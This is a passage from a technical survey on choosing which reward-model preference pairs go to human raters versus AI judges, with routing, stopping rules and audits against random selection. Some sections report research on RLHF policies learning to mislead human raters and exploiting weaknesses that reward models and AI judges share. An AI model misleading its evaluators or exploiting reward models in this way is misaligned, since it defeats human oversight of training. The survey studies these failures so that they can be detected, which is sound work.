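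In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

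Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with less encouraging results, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They chose datasets that were hard for AI models and collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model on 65.3%. People were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have reached 78.0%.

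The real routers fell far short of that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Differences in the confidence signals may explain part of the contrast with Jain and colleagues, who sampled 50 verdicts per sentence from a model trained for that task. Shi and colleagues' sampling-based signal used five answers from a general model. Human review can help a lot on hard outputs, but only if the router finds the cases where people are more accurate than the model.

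People have one advantage over a second AI judge, which is that their errors are less correlated with the model's. In the same study, the correlation was 0.41 between human errors and the model's errors, and 0.60 between the errors of two different AI models. Human corrections were also relatively common on tasks involving deception. A human label is therefore especially useful on a novel output that may have exploited a weakness that AI models share.

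Showing raters the AI's opinion can eliminate this advantage. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw three candidate answers from the model were 21% accurate on items the model got wrong, compared with 37% for unassisted raters. This comparison was not a controlled experiment, but Jain and colleagues found a similar problem. Their raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped. Routing combined with this evidence reached 91.3%, although the evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice.

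Training against a reward model might also make outputs harder for people to judge. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that raters agreed less about the harmfulness of outputs from GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models than about those from GPT-4o, which is a weak hint of a change over time. But raters also disagreed strongly about the outputs of Mistral's models, so newness is not the only explanation.

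The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where people's error rate rose after RLHF from 42.9% to 58.5% on questions about a story and from 31.3% to 45.7% on computer programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. The code cut the stories so short that the policy had too little text to answer about 87% of the questions, and the reward model was not given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the settings and did not rerun the human study. The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, though a policy may well become more persuasive when its training cannot reward correctness.

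Developers can measure the problem by mixing in test pairs with known answers. For example, if the policy has started to add assurances to wrong sums, they can write fifty more answers with assurances, some right and some wrong, and see how often raters are fooled. If raters are fooled too often, specialists may do better. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required a relevant degree for science pairs and software experience for code.

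Time is the other constraint. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, collecting three human votes on each of the 21,363 pairs that Xu, Lu and colleagues' router sent in its largest training run would take about 2,500 hours. Comparing two whole answers probably takes longer than checking a sentence. An AI judge can handle most of the pairs, leaving people those where its errors would matter most.

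### When to stop asking

Nobody knows in advance whether people will agree about a novel output. A simple rule is to ask three people independently and treat the pair as contested if they disagree. This rule wrongly marks many pairs as contested, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) excludes items with only three annotators for this reason, citing an estimate that two random mistakes might be a hundred times less likely than one.

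A better rule therefore requires at least two votes on each side:

1. Ask three people, without showing them each other's votes or an AI's verdict.
2. If all three agree, stop and accept their verdict.
3. If they split two to one, ask two more people.
4. If the result is four to one, accept the majority's verdict. Otherwise, treat the pair as contested and buy no more votes.

The table shows how often each rule calls a pair contested.

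| True share preferring A | Any split among three | Three votes, then two more if split | Average votes under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 56% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 48% | 23% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 14% | 2% | 3.3 |

In the earlier example, a fifth of pairs are true 50-50 pairs, and 95% of people agree on each of the others. Of the pairs called contested, 57% are 50-50 pairs under the simple rule and 87% under the second rule, which uses an average of 3.5 votes per pair. The second rule misses 44% of the 50-50 pairs, but it can still catch some of what it misses when the same style appears in other pairs.

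The amount of information each label adds also supports stopping at five votes. By the earlier calculation, the first label on a single pair with no similar ones in the data is worth 0.28 bits. After a three-two split, the next label is worth about 0.10 bits, so the money is usually better spent on another novel pair.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used a similar scheme. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. However, the researchers then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. With votes for A or B, that step would hide every contested pair, because any five votes include three that agree.

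Another common practice is to let a third person break ties. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a contest on judging which stories are similar, estimated that each of its annotators was right 78% of the time. When two such annotators agree, the chance that they are right is about 93%, if their errors are independent. When they disagree, their votes cancel out, and the third person's verdict is right only 78% of the time. On a contested pair there is no right answer, so the third vote only shows which side that person is on.

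Some splits still come from mistakes, so it helps to collect reasons with the votes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked for a justification of 10 to 50 words. If one rater points out a wrong dose that the others never mention, developers should mark that passage and send the pair to new raters before calling the pair contested. A unanimous vote can also be wrong, since all three raters may miss the same error.

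### Alternatives to another label

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. The simplest option is to train the reward model on the distribution of votes. If a share s of annotators chose A and the model predicts p, the loss is

−s·log(p) − (1 − s)·log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals s. After a three-one vote, the best reward difference is therefore log 3, or about 1.1. A majority label would instead count A as the certain winner and keep pushing the difference up.

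Label distributions make the reward model more accurate about people, but they alone do not protect a large minority, because a policy trained against that model may still serve only the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and the starting policy writes A and B equally often. With a KL penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.41/w). If w is 1, it writes A 60% of the time. If w is 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time, and if w is 0.01, the weight Xu, Lu and colleagues used, it writes A practically always.

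The policy can also ask the user what they meant. It can use Chow's rule to decide when to ask, treating a question as a rejection. Suppose a prompt has two readings, and answering the wrong one carries a penalty of 4 points. If the readings are equally likely, guessing carries an average penalty of 2 points, so the policy should ask whenever the penalty for asking is smaller. If one reading has a probability of 90%, choosing it carries an average penalty of only 0.4 points, and the annoyance of a question may outweigh that.

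Common evaluation methods discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to underspecified prompts on a ten-point scale. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Among benchmark prompts that one of their reward models flagged as divisive, a clarifying response lost in five cases out of six. Training with an AI judge may therefore make the policy stop asking, so developers who want clarifying questions have to reward them explicitly.

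A written rule is the third option and works best when the same dispute recurs. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find ambiguities and missing rules before the real annotation began, and the disagreements that remained were mostly boundary cases. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71 after Wang, Dong and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. They also removed unreliable annotators and outlying ratings, so the clearer rules account for only part of the increase.

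People should write these rules themselves, or at least check them carefully. For *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers. They matched the benchmark's verdicts 92% of the time when using criteria written by people, but only 61% when using criteria generated by a language model. Bad criteria can produce confident, consistent mistakes, which more labelling under the same criteria won't reveal.

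The last option is to exclude contested pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues dropped about 10% of their samples because the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, though they acknowledged that some of these differences reflected taste. HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out pairs with large disagreements. Exclusion is reasonable for near-ties, where either answer is acceptable, but for pairs that strongly divide people, it removes the evidence of that division, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other pairs.

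Discarding contested pairs can also cause routing errors. If the training data contain no disputes over refusals, for example, new ones may look unfamiliar, and a router that uses a distance-based score will send them to a judge as if they were merely novel. Developers can avoid this by leaving contested pairs out of the reward model's training but keeping the individual votes, both to train a contest score and to record which kinds of answer people have already judged.

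### Labelling and deciding

The main objection to withholding labels from contested pairs is that some of them need human attention even though another label would barely improve the reward model. Labels provide evidence about what people prefer, but someone still has to decide how the policy should behave, because it must respond to users even when people are evenly split.

Refusals on safety questions are the clearest case. In one MultiPref example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other lists some. Suppose the reward model accurately predicts that 55% of annotators prefer the list. If the developers do nothing further, training on that narrow majority will produce a model that almost always answers instead of refusing, even though nobody has considered whether it should.

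The share of annotators who consider an answer dangerous also doesn't measure the probability that it is dangerous. When 30% of them do, that minority may know something about chemistry that the others don't, or they may have reacted to an alarming word. To be cautious, developers sometimes refuse whenever anyone objects, but the results depend heavily on how many people they ask. If each annotator independently objects to a harmless answer 5% of the time, four annotators will block 19% of harmless answers and ten will block 40%.

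A stronger AI judge doesn't settle contested pairs neutrally either. Zhang and colleagues found that when one answer in a contested MultiPref pair complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also read the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and found the same split between compliance and refusal in 21 of them. The benchmark's own judge preferred compliance in all 21. Sending these pairs to a judge lets it answer a policy question that the developers should answer themselves.

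Xu, Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that a judge helps less here. Sending every safety pair to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy by only 1.7 points on RewardBench and 0.8 points on RM-Bench. In any case, accuracy on such pairs means agreement with the people who wrote the benchmark's answers, who had already decided what a model should refuse.

Who should make the decision depends on what people disagree about.

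| What people disagree about | Who can settle it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer contains an error | Careful readers or specialists | Mark the passage and ask again |
| What the user meant | The user | Ask, or answer both readings |
| Length, format or technical level | The user | Follow the user's stated preference, or a default where none is stated |
| Whether to refuse a risky request | The developers, with expert advice | Write a rule |
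| A moral question on which people have lasting differences | Nobody | Decide how the policy should handle the question |

The user can resolve a disagreement when the answer mainly affects them and they know the missing information. For example, a person choosing a necklace can say who it is for. Asking the user doesn't work for dangerous requests, because someone who wants instructions for a poison will prefer the answer that includes them, and other people bear the risk.

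Some questions remain contested even with full context. If a user asks whether to tell a friend about an unfaithful partner, reasonable people may disagree even after the user has told them everything about the friendship. The developers cannot settle the moral question either, so they can only decide whether the policy should recommend one course, set out the considerations on each side, or help the user think it through.

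Such decisions can be made by rule instead of pair by pair. In Zhang and colleagues' sample of diverging MultiPref pairs, disagreements about safety refusals influenced 16%. At that rate, the 2,500 contested pairs in the earlier batch would include about 400 such cases, and a few rules might cover most of them. The people writing the rules need to see a varied sample of the disputed answers and the annotators' reasons. Reviewing that sample is a better use of their time than adding a vote to each pair.

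Once a rule exists, human labels on these pairs become useful again. Annotators now judge which answer follows the rule rather than which they prefer, and most of them may agree on that even though their preferences differ. The old votes provide little information about which answer follows the rule, so the reward model's uncertainty about this is largely epistemic, and the first few labels can reduce it a lot.

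## Checking that the routing beats random selection

Choosing which pairs to label takes computation and engineering, while random selection takes almost none. Random selection also doesn't favour contested pairs, near-copies or gibberish. A routing rule is therefore worth running only if its labels improve the reward model, or the policy trained against it, more than the same number of labels on randomly chosen pairs would. Xu, Lu and colleagues' router beat random routing, but it was used to correct verdicts, not to choose training data. Findings differ on how much selection helps when choosing training data.

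### Four comparisons with random selection

The clearest saving comes from a 2024 method by Melo and colleagues, which adds a diversity term to the information gain from an ensemble of small networks. A prompt scores well on this term if its nearest neighbours in the pool are far away and the method has chosen few of them so far. Each choice lowers the scores of nearby prompts, so the next choice tends to fall elsewhere. The pool held about 92,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the method acquired 320 labels in each of 75 rounds.

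The method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit comparisons equally well. On summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit was about the same whether the frozen language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. Selecting by information gain without the diversity term did no better than random selection on Reddit, and only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct.

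Melo and colleagues also tried the combined score with total entropy in place of information gain, and it did much worse. This is the most direct evidence from human preference labels that a selection rule should leave out aleatoric uncertainty. However, the number of labels saved probably depends partly on the pool, which contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts. Each appeared six or seven times on average, so random selection often picked prompts it had already covered. It would probably waste fewer labels if the policy answered new prompts in every round.

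Zhao and Jun tested their argument for labelling near-ties with a simple score:

half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|.

The score is positive only when the interval includes zero, meaning the better answer is still in doubt. In the experiment, a linear reward was trained on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding Anthropic's human preference labels 50 at a time, and results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The score consistently gave better accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other rules. A rule based only on uncertainty did well early but then stopped improving. Picking the smallest estimated differences started slowly and caught up.

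They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favoured the routing method's picks at all three label budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero.

Their theory explains the saving in labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair, with a reward difference of 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly must give every kind about as many labels as the hardest one needs, so the total number of labels scales as 100/0.1², or 10,000. If the rule instead stops labelling each kind once the better answer is clear, the total scales as 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. Both figures omit constants and logarithms.

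In a test on synthetic data, choosing only the pairs with the smallest estimated reward differences did worse than every other rule, including random selection. Forty of the 100 pairs had small reward differences, and all forty lay along the same direction in feature space, so the rule used most of the labels on that direction.

The third comparison, from *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), used no human labels. A language model answers each question eight times and treats its most common final answer as the better one. The least consistent cases go to GPT-5, which is given the correct answer, along with some consistent cases whose questions are far from those the model is known to have judged correctly. The model also trains on its own verdicts for the remaining consistent cases and on new questions that it writes. GPT-5 supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds.

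The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three reasoning benchmarks after the fourth round.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Labels chosen by an older uncertainty rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Labels chosen by CoAct | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| CoAct's labels plus its own verdicts and questions | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

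On GSM8K, the full system beat random selection by 9 points, but its choice of labels accounted for less than 2 of them. On all three benchmarks, its labels alone did worse than the older rule's. The distance measure was good at finding errors, but that was evidently not enough to choose the best training data. Among the consistent cases the measure picked in the fourth round, the model's verdict was wrong 83% to 87% of the time.

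Selection also mattered less for a stronger model. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the five complete methods, including random selection, was 9 points with Llama and 1.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that started at 88%.

In the fourth comparison, *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that selecting pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The prompts came from Anthropic's data and UltraFeedback, and the labels came from three reward models of very different quality and from GPT-5 models.

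Selection did make training more stable in one fragile setting, though it did not improve the win rate. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, which lowered average accuracy on standard benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With selected pairs, average accuracy barely changed.

### Why the results differ

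The four studies tested different rules. Oh and colleagues' rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. A request for a story would score highly on this measure even if everyone agreed which of two stories was better. From those prompts, the rule takes the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. These are the pairs for which the policy most strongly favors one answer, and by the Fisher information formula their labels usually provide the least information. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about information gain from an ensemble.

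The older rule in the CoAct comparison comes from the same 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues, but Xu, Parmar and colleagues describe it as favouring pairs with low confidence, the opposite of the original paper's description. This difference may partly explain why the rule beat random selection in one paper and not in the other.

The studies also differed in how much room they left to improve on random selection. Melo and colleagues' pool was full of repeated prompts, and their small networks had to learn preferences from scratch. Oh and colleagues started from models already trained on the preferred answers and drew every candidate from the current policy, so random pairs were already relevant and varied.

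None of the four isolates the case that matters most here, in which a policy drifts into outputs that are absent from its reward model's training data. Selection can improve most on random sampling there, because random sampling rarely picks up a new style while it is still uncommon. But the uncertainty estimates are also least reliable there.

### Score margins as a routing signal

A simpler router has a language model score each answer and sends the pair to a human when the scores are close. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 once each prompt's average was removed. Picking the top-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection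 would have achieved over a random pick.

Much of the problem came from how GPT-5 used the scale. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. A router that escalates small margins could not rank the tied pairs. It would also accept many errors, because GPT-5 picked the wrong answer in about a third of the pairs where both it and the reference had a preference.

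Most of the tied pairs were not hard to judge. In another set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% when GPT-5 compared the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately. Among pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference had a preference, direct comparison picked a winner 98% of the time and was right in 79% of those cases. Sending these ties to people would have used human labels on a problem that asking the judge for a direct comparison mostly solves.

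As a judge, GPT-5 was better calibrated when it stated a probability that A was better than when its confidence was taken from the probabilities of its output tokens. The average calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. A stated probability is therefore a better basis for a router, but it still mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

Preference datasets rarely have enough votes per pair to show where a model's error is reducible. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Eight other datasets cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL has guesses at the ages of people in photographs. They used the distribution of labels for each image to approximate the best possible prediction, which let them calculate a model's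 regret on that image.

Fourteen methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty were ranked on three tasks: detecting outliers, finding the images with the most regret, and choosing images to label. If two tasks favour the same methods, the correlation between their rankings is close to 1. The correlation between detecting outliers and finding regret was at most 0.18 on CIFAR-10H, 0.21 in the median of the eight-dataset group, and about 0.5 to 0.6 on APPA-REAL. The correlation between choosing images to label and finding regret was 0.18, −0.06 and −0.08, in the same order.

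Deep Deterministic Uncertainty's feature density, for example, was the best outlier detector on average in the eight-dataset group, with an AUROC of 0.92. But it came fourteenth of fifteen at finding regret (that group included one extra variant), and it ranked images by regret barely better than a random order would. A good score on an out-of-distribution benchmark is therefore no evidence that a novelty measure will find the reward model's mistakes.

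The rankings of methods for choosing labels call for some caution, because each method retrained its own network and some networks learn better than others. A cleaner experiment used one kind of network throughout and chose images by their true values, which a real system would not know. It ran on seven datasets, usually starting with 500 labelled images and adding 500 in each of eight rounds. The table averages the published accuracies over rounds and datasets.

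| Images chosen for labelling | Majority label revealed | All votes revealed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Most regret | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| Most total error | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Most disagreement among people | 68.9% | 75.2% |

Choosing the images that people disagreed about most was the worst strategy in both columns. It scored almost 5 points lower than random selection when the network received only the majority label, and about 2 points lower when it received the split of votes. This supports the advice to avoid contested cases, particularly when a single label hides the disagreement. The Dirty-MNIST results also support it, but the ambiguity in that dataset is artificial.

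Labelling the images with the most regret was generally no better than labelling at random. With majority labels, it did worse than random in every run on six of the seven datasets. Ordinary scores such as the entropy of the network's own prediction beat regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. Timing may partly explain this, since high-regret images may be less useful to a network that hasn't yet learned the basics. By the last round, the networks trained on those images had overtaken random selection on five of the seven datasets with majority labels.

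On APPA-REAL, choosing by true regret did help. It reduced the error in predicted age by about 3% when the network was trained on all the votes and 8% when trained on one label per image. The network used frozen features from a model that had already learnt to estimate age, so it may have learnt more from each difficult face. A reward model built on a capable language model is arguably closer to this case than to a network learning plankton species from a few hundred pictures.

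Pairs with low epistemic uncertainty can therefore be skipped, but high epistemic uncertainty alone is not enough reason to label a pair. The model must also be able to learn from the label, and the label must improve the model's verdicts on other pairs.

### Unlearnable outliers

In a 2021 paper, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, active learning generally failed to beat random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of examples that the models did not learn, such as questions that required outside knowledge or reading text in the picture. Selection worked better as the researchers removed such examples from the pool.

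Regret can stay high on these examples no matter how many labels are collected. Paplhám and colleagues measure it against the best possible predictor of any kind, so part of it is what the reject-option literature calls bias, meaning error that comes from the limits of the network.

Preference data can contain the same problem. Suppose two long proofs differ only in one step, which specialists can check but a small reward model cannot. The members of an ensemble of such models may rely on different irrelevant features and disagree strongly, so the pair seems to offer a large information gain. The next pair like it also seems to, because training on the first label doesn't help the ensemble judge the second pair.

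Measures of distance have a related weakness called the noisy-TV problem. The name comes from a thought experiment in which a curious agent watches random static indefinitely. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly on their diversity term if they are scattered across the feature space. Suppose 100 of 10,000 policy outputs are gibberish, each unlike the others. A rule that favors novelty and variety may choose all of them, using up a fifth of a 500-label budget.

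A small experiment can identify an unlearnable group. Developers label 100 pairs of the suspected kind, train the reward model on half and test it on the other half. A model that guesses will get 50% right, give or take 7 points. If people agree about these pairs and the model's accuracy stays near 50%, more labels are unlikely to help, and the model needs better features, a longer input or a larger network. Until then, developers should not use its judgments of such pairs to train the policy. They can send the pairs to a judge that can check the answers, or set the pairs' reward differences to zero.

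### An audit with a random arm

These results make it risky to assume that a router works because it did in someone else's experiment. A team can test its own in five steps:

1. Take one batch of outputs from the current policy. Let the router choose 500 pairs, and draw another 500 at random.
2. Train two copies of the same reward model, one on each set of labels, with the same settings. Repeat this with several random seeds.
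3. Collect up to five votes on each of 100 escalated pairs and 100 random ones, using the stopping rule described earlier.
4. Test both reward models on new policy outputs that neither has trained on.
5. Train a policy against each reward model and have people compare the two policies' answers.

It is useful to add a third arm that ranks pairs by total entropy, because if it does as well as the router, separating the two kinds of uncertainty has gained nothing. This can easily happen, as on CIFAR-10H, where ranking images by total error gives almost the same order as ranking them by regret, with a correlation of 0.99.

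The votes from step 3 can be used to estimate how many escalated pairs are contested, but the count has to be corrected for the stopping rule's errors. The rule marks 56% of evenly split pairs as contested, and 2% of pairs on which 95% of people agree. If it marks 20 of the 100 escalated pairs, and every pair is one of these two kinds, the true share of contested pairs is about (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.56 − 0.02), or 33%. The uncertainty is about 7 points either way, and pairs with 80-20 splits would make the estimate too high.

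The random pairs give a baseline for the share of contested pairs in the escalated set. In the earlier batch of 10,000, a quarter of all pairs were contested, and a good novelty detector reduced that share to 14% among the labelled pairs. If the escalated set has as high a share of contested pairs as the random set, this suggests that the novelty score is not separating novel pairs from contested ones.

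Step 4 needs new outputs because a fixed test set stops representing what the policy writes as the policy changes. The pairs should be a random sample of everything the policy writes, including pairs that the router would accept, since only these can reveal errors that all ensemble members share. The sample must also be large enough to include rare exploits. If an exploit appears in one pair in 200, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of missing it, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 1,000.

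### How many test pairs

Small differences in accuracy take many labels to detect. Suppose random labels give a reward model an accuracy of 70% and the router's labels give 72%. If each model has its own test pairs, the number of pairs per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28] / 0.02² ≈ 8,100.

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need 16,200 labels in total, far more than the training budget it is meant to evaluate.

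Testing both models on the same pairs takes much less data than testing them on separate pairs. When the models choose the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 10% of pairs, a two-point gap in accuracy means that the router's model alone is right on 6% and the other model alone on 4%. About 2,000 pairs are then enough, and people need to label only the 200 or so on which the models differ. The router's model is expected to be right on about 120 of those and the other model on about 80.

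| Test design | Pairs scored by the models | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs for each model | 16,200 | 16,200 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 20% | 3,900 | 780 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

Labelling only the outputs on which the models disagree measures the gap in accuracy between them but not the accuracy of either, so the random sample of all outputs is still necessary. Pairs on which people disagree also shrink the gap. If people split evenly on a quarter of the test pairs, every model is right on half of those, so a two-point difference overall requires a 2.7-point difference on the rest.

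More test pairs don't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be luck. With five runs per arm, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 0.6 points.

Detecting a 55% win rate in a direct comparison of the two trained policies takes about 780 prompts, with one human verdict on each. The verdicts should come from people, or at least from a judge that played no part in training. In Oh and colleagues' runs with a weak reward model as the judge, win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Running both policies on benchmarks would reveal such a drop.

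The result should also account for the time selection takes. A cycle that takes 20 times as long is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies each label in seconds, but it may be well worth the time when each label takes a specialist half an hour.

### Symptoms of common failures

A router can lose to random selection for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The audit data usually narrow them down.

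| Symptom | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated pairs are contested as often as random pairs, or more often | The score measures total uncertainty | Use information gain, and put a novelty test first |
| Escalated pairs share a few prompts or one style | The batch contains near-copies | Score the batch as a whole, or add a diversity term |
| People agree on a kind of pair, but accuracy on it stays near 50% after training | The outliers are unlearnable for this model | Stop labelling them, and improve the model or its input |
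| People nearly always confirm the reward model's verdict on escalated pairs | The outputs are novel but harmless | Raise the novelty threshold for that style |
| The random sample contains confident errors that the router accepted | Ensemble members share a blind spot | Label more of that kind, and add members from other pretrained models |
| The share of flagged pairs jumps after a reward model update, with the same policy | The thresholds are out of date | Recompute the features and reset the thresholds |
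| Raters fail on test pairs with known answers | The outputs mislead people or are too hard for them | Use specialists, or provide evidence for checking |
| Reward accuracy rises, but people do not prefer the new policy | The test pairs differ from what the policy now writes | Draw new test pairs from the trained policy |

One failure can hide another. For example, if near-copies fill half a batch, even a good novelty score will look no better than chance. Redundancy is the easiest failure to rule out, because counting distinct prompts and styles requires no labels.
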